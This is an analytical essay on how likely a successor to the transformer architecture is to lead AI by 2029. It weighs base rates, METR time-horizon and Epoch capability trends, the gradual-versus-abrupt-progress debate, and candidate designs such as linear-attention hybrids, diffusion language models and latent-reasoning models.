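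Here $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Sevilla and Erdil set $k$ to the number of events plus one. The added imaginary event keeps the forecaster from concluding that something is impossible because it hasn't happened yet. If the period starts at an event, the forecaster doesn't count that event, which lowers $k$ by one.

For the three shifts since 2012, $k$ is 3 and the chance of another within two and a half years is 37%. This is close to the 39% from the simple formula, but only because we leave out one event and add an imaginary one, and the two changes cancel. For the single change of architecture, $k$ is 2 and the chance is 27%, nearly double the 15% from the simple formula. Without the imaginary event it would be 14%, so that event accounts for about half of the 27%.

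That is a lot to take on trust. According to *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Laplace's rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and it is better to choose the starting assumption from comparable cases or common sense. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their own version will do badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait. A forecaster with such a reason can build it in. Suppose that before looking at AI she would have guessed one replacement in 20 years, and she gives that guess the weight of 20 years of data. She then has two events in 35 years, and the chance within two and a half years is

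$$1-\left(1+\frac{2.5}{35}\right)^{-2}\approx 13\%$$

Anything from 13% to 27% is a defensible starting estimate of the chance that a new architecture takes the lead. The replacement rate behind the 27% is very uncertain. The middle 80% of its distribution runs from one replacement every 28 years to one every four years, which gives a chance between 8% and 48%. The 27% already averages over these possibilities, so the forecaster doesn't need to adjust it for this uncertainty. But because the base rate is so uncertain, good evidence about particular rival designs should move her forecast a long way from it.

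### More researchers, and more invested in one design

A constant rate assumes that the next few years will be like the average of the past fifteen. Far more people work on AI now than in 2012, and if new designs arrive in proportion to the effort spent looking for them, the rate should be higher. Doubling it would raise the 15% to 28%. But the historical evidence that more research brings more discontinuities is weak. Grace finds no obvious increase in their rate since 1800, and seven of the nine robust ones since 1900 had happened by 1960. The world has spent far more on research since then, so perhaps researchers find the easy ideas first.

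Heavy investment in a single design, on the other hand, makes a replacement less likely. Rush expected to lose his bet with Frankle because companies plan large training runs years ahead and chip makers build for the design that already works. A challenger also has to beat a transformer that has been refined for nine years. Nothing has replaced the transformer since 2017, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it. If replacements come once every 15 years on average, there is a 55% chance of going nine years without one. At twice that rate the chance is 30%, so the lack of a replacement is mild evidence against doubling the rate. Without better data on either effect, it seems reasonable to assume that the two cancel out.

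### Do closely watched fields advance gradually?

In September 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or abruptly. Much of their disagreement was about technology in general. Christiano argued that when something is obviously valuable, many people work on it and find the easy improvements early, so large jumps happen mostly where few people had been trying. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest, and even then he thought the jump was only a few years' worth of progress. He also expects a new technology to start out worse than the old one, and he expects people in a big field to notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes.

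Yudkowsky replied that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear pile, if each splitting atom sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out, but if it sets off 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. He thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. He also noted that nobody had launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. His main example was humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains but very different effects on the world. One can always find a forerunner in hindsight, but it may not have given anyone much warning.

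Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, whereas engineers aim directly at usefulness. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives much the same answer, and finds no compelling reason to put AI above a base rate that it calls "extremely low". But that description rested on about five verified examples, and by 2020 Grace thought discontinuities were more common than she had believed. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that a small design change can produce a very large gain in ability. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how often engineers come across such changes.

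The historical data partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI Impacts found large discontinuities in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a secondary feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and in none of the six that measured roughly what the product was for. That favours Christiano, although six trends are very few. Transatlantic flight is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as the ocean liners of 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of steady improvement appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. But Grace notes that in a similar case, the intercontinental missile, someone who followed the progress of rockets could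 have predicted the jump. A new architecture might likewise improve steadily in small models and then seem like a sudden advance when a company trains a large one.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to gain value along a fairly smooth curve. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Yudkowsky's view is a good reason to keep some probability on extreme outcomes, but it allows too wide a range to help a forecaster choose a base rate.

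In a later discussion, Christiano wrote that AI was "reasonably likely" to look fairly different within 20 years, but "kind of unlikely" to within five. If "kind of unlikely" means a 20% chance, the constant rate is about 0.045 a year. That gives 59% over 20 years, which fits "reasonably likely" well, and 11% over two and a half years, slightly below the base rate for a new architecture. As of October 2026, nearly five years later, he has been right about architecture, but reasoning models make it debatable whether he has been right about training.

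Christiano's critics in that discussion suggested that a really new idea often changes the speed of progress more than its level. Grace saw signs of this too. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace made this observation quickly and says it needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a sudden jump should expect faster progress to continue, rather than a pause while the old trend catches up.

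## Extending trends across a change of design

Forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do in 2029 by extending a trend in measured performance, since they cannot infer it from the chance of a new architecture. Such a trend can outlast the design it began with. For instance, time horizons kept growing when reasoning models arrived. But trends also change slope, and choosing the wrong slope can cause more forecast error than noisy data.

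### Why a line can stay straight

A single technique tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It improves slowly while few people understand it, then quickly, then slowly again as engineers use up what it has to offer. Suppose engineers start on a new technique every $T$ years, and each adds the same amount $a$ to the logarithm of performance $C$. Then

$$\log C(t)=\sum_i\frac{a}{1+e^{-(t-iT)/s}}$$

where $i$ numbers the techniques and $s$ sets how drawn out each curve is. Once several curves are under way, the total rises by $a$ in every stretch of $T$ years. Performance grows exponentially in the long run, although no single technique does.

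Growth looks smoother when the curves overlap more. If each technique takes $T$ years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, the growth rate stays within about 20% of its average. If each takes $T/3$ years, growth almost stops between techniques and peaks at more than three times the average rate.

The argument for extending a trend across a change of design fails if no successor is ready when the current technique stops yielding gains, or if the next technique brings a much larger or faster gain than earlier ones did. The first case is hard to foresee because the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data, because tiny differences in the measurements would produce wildly different ceilings.

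Besides overlap between techniques, growth in hardware performance and spending helps hold a trend steady. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for one decade. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year or more, meaning that the computation needed for a given result falls by that factor. Together, these rates multiply to about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware and spending account for 55% of that growth, and a new architecture that runs on the same chips would benefit from both. This is probably the best reason to expect a trend to survive a change of design. It is also a reason to expect a slowdown if spending stops growing, whatever the design.

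### One invention or many small ones

The remaining 45% comes from better algorithms, where a new architecture could matter a great deal. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score in image recognition has fallen about threefold a year. They cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues for a similar or perhaps faster pace in language models, and later estimates of about sixfold a year across many benchmarks. They attribute most of this progress to accumulated small improvements rather than to breakthroughs like the transformer.

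The share of progress credited to a new design, rather than to small improvements, can depend on the size of the model used to measure it. Suppose the old design needs $gC^{1+\delta}$ computation to match what the new design does with $C$. The new design is then $gC^{\delta}$ times as efficient, a factor that grows with $C$ if $\delta$ is positive. Say $\delta$ is 0.2 and the new design is twice as efficient in a small experiment. In a training run that uses a million times as much computation, it is 32 times as efficient. If the small improvements of the period together multiply efficiency by 100 at both scales, the new design accounts for 13% of the total gain (in logarithms) in the small experiment and 43% in the large run.

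Those numbers are invented, but the transformer may well follow the pattern. The fading memory of recurrent networks hurts their performance more as texts get longer, and developers tend to train larger models on longer texts. A researcher who compares the two designs on a single processor could therefore underrate the transformer. Researchers could also misjudge its possible successors, because a design that shows a 20% saving in a small test could save more or less than that at full scale.

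The exact share of past algorithmic progress that came from the transformer has a limited effect on a forecast of two to three years. Suppose algorithms improved threefold a year for eleven years, a factor of about 177,000, and the transformer contributed a factor of 30 to that total. Without it, the yearly improvement would have been 2.2-fold. Combined with growth in hardware and spending, that rate gives about 200 times as much effective computing power after 30 months, compared with about 420 times at the full rate. A forecaster who expects no comparable invention in that period should therefore roughly halve the projected growth in effective computing power. Disagreements about the slope of capability itself are much larger than this correction.

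### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a formula for the error to expect when extending a trend. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

Each year the level moves by a constant drift $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. Each shock shifts the level permanently, whereas in an ordinary line fit the data should return to the line.

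The forecaster doesn't know $\mu$, so she uses the average of the last $m$ yearly steps. Her forecast $\tau$ years ahead can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes a variance of $K^2\tau$. Her estimate of the drift is also off, with a variance of $K^2/m$, and she multiplies that mistake by $\tau$ when she extends the line. Together these give

$$\text{error variance}=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

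With $m=8$, the bracket is 3.28 at two and a half years and 22.5 at ten. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.6 times as large at ten years. If the forecaster also has to estimate $K$, the expected squared error rises by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$ at every distance, so the ratio does not change.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, as if from past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice what the simple formula gives, apparently because years of unusually fast cost declines tend to follow one another. Allowing for this raises the ratio above from 2.6 to about 2.8.

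Some of these technologies had clear breaks in their trends, and Farmer and Lafond did not remove them. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to defeat forecasting. This is encouraging, but they had started with 66 technologies and kept those whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, was among the 13 they dropped.

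A paradigm shift breaks the assumption that the drift $\mu$ is constant. The formula allows for random shocks and a poor estimate of the drift, but not for a drift that changes after the forecast. If the drift wanders, squared errors can grow even faster than $\tau^2$. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records, up to 16 yearly steps, gave better forecasts, as they should if drifts are roughly constant. It's not clear that longer records help in AI, where most of the dispute over the time horizon is about whether to use data from before 2024.

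### METR's time horizons

METR gives AI models a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them too, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then fits a curve to each model's results, so that the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\cdot4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of $h$ when $\beta$ is 1. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and a model usually finishes the task much faster than a person would. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project when they start.

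The first five rows below are from METR's January revision (2026), which predates a March correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The interval in the last row is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
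| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The doubling time depends on the start date. In the January revision it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, the figure since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the early versions of GPT-4 did worse on the new set.

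Noise in the human completion times affects the slope of the trend less than it affects the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in those times included, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Counting the failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could change the slope as well.

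By early 2026 METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models. None of its 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31. A few tasks can therefore change a model's measured horizon a lot. In March, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 without the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did so well on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Fitting other reasonable curves to the results lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Since May 2026 METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set of tasks.

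In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the software trend should therefore be slow to apply the result to research as a whole.

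### Did reasoning models steepen the slope?

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. It combines the results of many AI systems on many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each system's ability and each test's difficulty together, so systems that took different tests can be scored on one scale. Genewein and colleagues regard linking tests in this way as a sound basis for extrapolation. The index also suits questions about a change of design, because a successor to the transformer could be scored the same way.

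Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score therefore rose 16.5 points in the 21 months before o1's release and 24.7 points in the 21 months after it.

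The timing makes reasoning models the obvious candidate explanation, although the bend falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1. That gap is only weak evidence against them, because if performance jumps and then also grows faster, two connected straight lines fitted to the data will meet before the jump. With slopes of about 8 and 15 points a year, a three-point jump in September would be enough to put the bend in April.

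Time horizons show a similar pattern, but part of the jump comes from using task length to measure difficulty. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, little better than GPT-4's more than a year earlier. Then o1 reached 40 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4o to o1 falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, and so does much of the data behind the 89-day doubling time.

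Between February 2025 and February 2026, the best horizon rose from one hour to 12 hours, doubling roughly every three months. With the lower figure of 7 hours for Opus 4.6, it doubled about every four months. So the faster growth looks real, and four months seems a better estimate of its doubling time than 89 days.

A single new training method would explain a sudden jump more easily than it would explain two years of faster growth. The most likely explanation for the sustained growth is that developers kept enlarging the reinforcement-learning stage, which had started out small. DeepSeek-R1 shows how much that stage can add to an unchanged architecture. If this explanation is right, some of the extra speed should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget, as it already does in some training runs, because it can then grow only as fast as the budget.

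Progress at Anthropic has sped up again, according to a November 2026 report by METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that training computation didn't grow faster over that time. It attributes most of the acceleration, about 80% by its uncertain estimate, to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

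That finding deserves less weight than a measurement anyone can check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It adds that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue for a one-time jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The steeper slope appears when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

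Reasoning models probably caused a good part of the speed-up in 2024, though nobody has separated their effect from the effects of growing investment and changes in the tests. They are a poor explanation for a second speed-up that began more than a year later. Both happened without a replacement for the transformer, so a forecaster who assumed constant growth as long as the architecture stayed the same would have been wrong both times.

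### Thirty months from 16 hours

Suppose a forecaster starts from a horizon of 16 hours, the top of METR's reliable range in mid-2026, and wants a figure for 30 months later. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it reaches

$$16\times2^{30/d}\ \text{hours}$$

The table converts the results at 2,000 working hours a year.

| Assumed doubling time | Time horizon after 30 months | In working time |
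|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 310 hours | 2 months |
| 7 months, changing to 4 months halfway | 950 hours | 6 months |
| 131 days | 2,000 hours | 1 year |
| 4 months | 2,900 hours | 1½ years |
| 89 days | 19,600 hours | 10 years |

The slowest and fastest slopes give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 60, and METR published support for both in the same month. The 95% interval around the 131-day figure, 107 to 161 days, gives forecasts from 5,900 hours down to about 800, a factor of only seven. Rounding 196 days up to seven months also lowers the forecast from 400 hours to 310. Better curve-fitting can narrow the range around a slope, but it can't determine which slope will apply in 2028.

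The starting value matters much less. If the true horizon was 8 hours when she thought it was 16, every figure in the table would be halved, but her dates would be off by only one doubling time, which is at most seven months.

Farmer and Lafond offer a rough way to put an interval around the slower forecast. In their data, technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, with $K$ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate in natural logarithms. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19, so $K$ would be about 0.92. For a forecast two and a half years ahead, based on eight yearly steps of past data, the 80% interval would extend about tenfold in each direction, from 30 to 3,300 hours. This extrapolates beyond their data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, had a rate of only 0.84 and no series measured AI. Still, the interval only just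 includes the 2,900 hours forecast from the four-month slope, so someone who believed firmly in the old trend would have to treat the recent trend's forecast as close to her upper limit.

A horizon of 2,900 hours would still apply only to the kind of task METR uses. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier and that the gap between the two is widening. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and those months may not be typical because OpenAI repeatedly paused work on its most capable models. But METR also finds that its agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The gap between tests and the world doesn't always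 run in the same direction, since forecasters in the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed, were close on most benchmarks for 2025 but far too low on revenue. For a question about work inside a company, even a short series of data from inside companies is a better starting point than the 16-hour horizon.

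## Judging which rival designs could take over in time

A forecaster has to look at the candidate designs themselves, because a base rate doesn't identify which one might take over. A common rule of thumb is that whatever dominates in three years has probably been published already. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said much the same about whatever would follow deep learning. If the rule is right, the forecaster only has to judge how far each published candidate has got.

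### From first paper to leading model

For each idea, the table compares the date of the first well-known paper with the date of first use in a leading model, meaning one at or near the best in its field at the time. Some of the choices are debatable. Chain of thought, the forerunner of reasoning models, means prompting a language model to write out intermediate steps.

| Idea | First paper | First use in a leading model | Lag |
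|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 2.0 years |
| Transformer | June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 1.0 year |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | January 2017 | Mistral's Mixtral, December 2023 | 6.9 years |
| Chain of thought, then reasoning models | January 2022 | Preview of OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 2.7 years |
| Linear attention | June 2020 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6.1 years |
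| State-space layers | October 2021 | No clear case by November 2026 | over 5 years |

The transformer was the fastest, at one year, and its first paper set a record in translation. Taken literally, the rule fails for three of the five ideas that succeeded, since those three each took less than three years. Someone forecasting in early 2015 which design would lead language processing in mid-2018 couldn't have found the transformer in any paper.

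The rule does better if the question is about a takeover at any time in the period, because an early takeover can only come from a paper that already exists. Suppose a takeover happens within the next $h$ years and is equally likely at any moment. If the lag is $L$, the design is still unpublished today only if the takeover comes more than $L$ years from now. Averaging over $n$ past lags gives

$$P(\text{unpublished today})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{L_i}{h}\right)$$

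With the five completed lags and $h=2.5$, only the transformer (0.6) and attention (0.2) contribute, and the result is 16%. So if the chance of a new leading architecture is 15%, between two and three percentage points of that is for designs that nobody has published. Five cases are very few, but before allowing for secrecy, 16% is probably too high if anything, because both short lags date from a time when training a leading model took little compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger transformer in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

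A new design takes longer to become standard than to be used for the first time. Mixture-of-experts layers took about eight years to become standard. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major open model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses them.

None of this makes any particular paper a good bet. The writer Gwern's list of proposed alternatives to full attention includes Informer, Combiner, OmniNet and Scatterbrain, all from 2020 or 2021, which few people outside the field will have heard of. The rule also works only for families of designs, not exact versions. For example, Moonshot published the specific kind of linear attention used in Kimi K3 only nine months before K3 came out.

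### A ladder of evidence

To separate the few serious candidates from the many papers, it helps to ask how demanding a test each design has passed.

1. A good score on a small benchmark. The design can learn something, but its developer may have picked a test that suits it and trained on similar examples.
2. A win over a strong transformer at equal training computation. Much depends on "strong", since researchers tend to tune their own design more carefully than the one they want to beat.
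3. A gain that holds as scale grows. Researchers train both designs at several budgets and compare the fitted curves.
4. Use in a leading open model. Somebody has risked a very large training run, and outsiders can test the result.
5. Use in a leading product, where the design also has to be cheap and reliable enough for millions of users.

Linear attention and its state-space relatives took about three and a half years to get from the first paper to Mamba, a serious competitor to transformers in small tests with equal compute. They took another two and a half years to reach Kimi K3. But the last stage can be quick. Moonshot went from a test model with 48 billion weights to K3, with 2.8 trillion, in nine months. A candidate now on the third rung could therefore easily lead by 2029, while one on the first would have to advance much faster than linear attention did.

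### Hybrid models

A hybrid's attention layers can look up any earlier token exactly, but its other layers have only a running memory of fixed size. In plain linear attention, each new value is simply added to whatever the memory already holds under a similar key, so entries blur together. The layers in recent hybrids first look up what the memory returns for the new key, and then write only the difference:

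$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes. If $\beta_t=1$ and the key has length one, then $S_tk_t=v_t$, so the new value replaces the old one. Alibaba uses Gated DeltaNet in its Qwen models, and Moonshot uses Kimi Delta Attention in K3. Both methods also let old content fade.

The main attraction is lower memory use. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published designs, lists memory use of 27 kilobytes per token for a model with K3's layers, or about 27 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens. If all 93 layers used the same full attention, that text would need about 105 gigabytes.

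A year earlier it was unclear whether such layers would work in large models. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid with 80 billion weights, came out in September 2025 (Qwen, 2026). It did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B (Marie, *Qwen3.5*, 2026), although it had also trained on less than half as much text. Five months later Alibaba released a model with 397 billion weights in which, according to Qwen's model card, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of the earlier test model. Moonshot also kept all 69 linear layers in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026.

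A competitor's decision to copy a design is stronger evidence for it than its developer's decision to keep using it, since the developer may just be stubborn. Zhipu AI used a competitor's linear attention design, Kimi Delta Attention, in GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion weights. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 11 other attention layers. But Zhipu left the linear layers out of its larger GLM-5.4 in November.

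The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2. MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention still had "some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention. According to VentureBeat, the company found that linear and windowed variants made the model worse at connecting clues scattered across a long document, and that this weakness appeared at larger scale.

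These results seem to contradict *Every Attention Matters* (2025), whose scaling curves show hybrids consistently beating full attention at equal training computation, even with seven linear layers to each attention layer. But the curves measure average error in predicting text, and most tokens don't depend on information far back in the text. If a hybrid's error is 0.01 lower on 99% of tokens and 0.5 higher on the 1% that require an exact lookup, its average error is still about 0.005 lower, but users who need it to search a long contract will find it worse. The paper also introduces two hybrid models, so its choice of measure isn't disinterested.

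Caution has some theoretical support. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, on the tasks it studies, adding even exponentially many linear layers to a few attention layers gains little. Such proofs concern what a network could compute at all, and are weaker evidence of what it learns in practice. MiniMax's experiments used an older kind of linear attention, without the correction step described above. I give more weight to K3's success at a much larger scale, which suggests that hybrids can work, though not that they are better.

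Transformers with sparse attention are also strong competitors to hybrids. In sparse attention, a small learned component picks a limited number of earlier tokens, often 2,048, and the layer attends only to those. Raschka's gallery lists 19 models with more than 100 billion weights from 1 September to 23 November 2026. Ten use sparse attention in at least some layers. Only four are hybrids in which attention makes up less than half of the mixing layers, and two of those are versions of K3. None of the 19 models has dropped attention entirely.

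Of the three questions about 2029, this makes "minority" more likely than the base rate for a new architecture and "absence" much less likely. "Adoption" would clearly resolve as no if the question closed today.

In its announcement of K3, Moonshot claims about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, the predecessor it released in July 2025 (Kimi, 2026). That figure combines the new layers with changes to the experts, the data and the training recipe, so nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from linear attention. The gain is also slightly less than the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the whole field, so K3 looks like ordinary progress even on Moonshot's own figures. Moonshot also concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

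### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several in each pass. In training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens and the network learns to restore them. The network is usually a transformer, so diffusion would replace the training objective and the way the model generates text, but not attention.

Diffusion models can produce text faster than autoregressive ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, cite open diffusion models that are about 2.5 times as fast at similar accuracy, and commercial ones whose makers claim up to ten times. But an earlier study had found that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training computation to predict text equally well.

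Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models, with up to 2.1 billion weights, to check this. The old scoring method, which averages over random orders of filling in the blanks that the models never use in practice, gave a multiple of 17.8. Scoring the same models in the order they do use reduced it to 12.8. The rest of the improvement came from a more efficient network layout and from splitting the text into blocks, which the model writes in sequence, using diffusion only inside each block. With both changes, the multiple was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for 8 and 3.0 for 4. A model with one-token blocks would be an ordinary language model, so much of the gap closes because smaller blocks make the diffusion model more like an ordinary one.

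The gap doesn't close noticeably with scale either, and it persisted in a test at three times the largest budget used in the fit. If the fitted curves are extended further, no diffusion variant catches up before about $10^{30}$ operations, ten thousand times the $10^{26}$ used as the threshold for a serious commitment in Manifold's question about state-space models. That extrapolation is much too long to trust, but it gives no reason to expect diffusion models to take the lead within three years.

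Diffusion could still pay off for a developer who spends far more on serving a model than on training it. For blocks of 16 tokens the training multiple is 6.3. If serving costs fall by a factor of 2.5, the total is lower once

$$6.3\,T+\frac{S}{2.5}<T+S,\qquad\text{or}\qquad S>8.8\,T$$

where $T$ is what it costs to train the ordinary model and $S$ what it costs to serve it. A developer can also avoid much of the training cost by converting an ordinary model, which is how Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, reached 100 billion weights. And a shortage of text would help one variety. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that models trained to repair randomly replaced tokens, instead of blanks, need more weights but less data, and tests this with up to 10 billion weights.

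### Reasoning in internal vectors

A reasoning model has to turn each step into a token before it can go on. A choice among 250,000 possible tokens carries at most 18 bits of information, whereas an internal vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 65,000. Much of that extra capacity may be useless, but it is why some researchers want models to reason in the vectors and write out only the answer. People would then no longer be able to read the steps.

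The best-publicised example in 2026 is BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. BDH-CQ reads the examples into a recurrent memory $S_K$ and then repeatedly updates a workspace $H$:

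$$H_{r+1}=F(H_r,S_K)$$

After a set number of rounds, the model converts the workspace into an answer. With 150 million weights and two attempts per puzzle, it solved 29.5% of the 400 public puzzles, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle.

Pathway (2026) advertises this as about 11 times cheaper than a small OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scores 34.2%. The ratio would have been 57 a few weeks earlier, before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, so it doesn't measure architecture. Pathway also compares its own hardware cost with a retail price, and a system trained on ARC-style puzzles with a general-purpose model. Live Science notes that many other models score much higher.

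The more useful comparison is with a small transformer trained for the same puzzles. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, by mvakde, reports that an ordinary four-layer transformer with 28 million weights scored 27.5% on the same public set, and that training and running it took two hours and about $2. The 95% interval for BDH-CQ is 25% to 34%, so the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. The test isn't like for like, because the transformer also trains on the evaluation puzzles, with the answers hidden, and BDH-CQ doesn't. Still, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already described networks with 7 million weights as competitive, so a decent ARC score from a small model is weak evidence for a new architecture.

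BDH-CQ is on the first rung. Engdahl and colleagues' own follow-up tests are more informative than its headline score. The model applied new colour substitutions correctly 96 times out of 96. After seeing examples of sorting up to four bars by height, it sorted five almost perfectly but got only 1 of 24 right with eight. Engdahl and colleagues describe an independent audit that reproduced the main score, but the auditors are co-authors and had no access to the weights. The company also keeps the update rules and the full training recipe secret.

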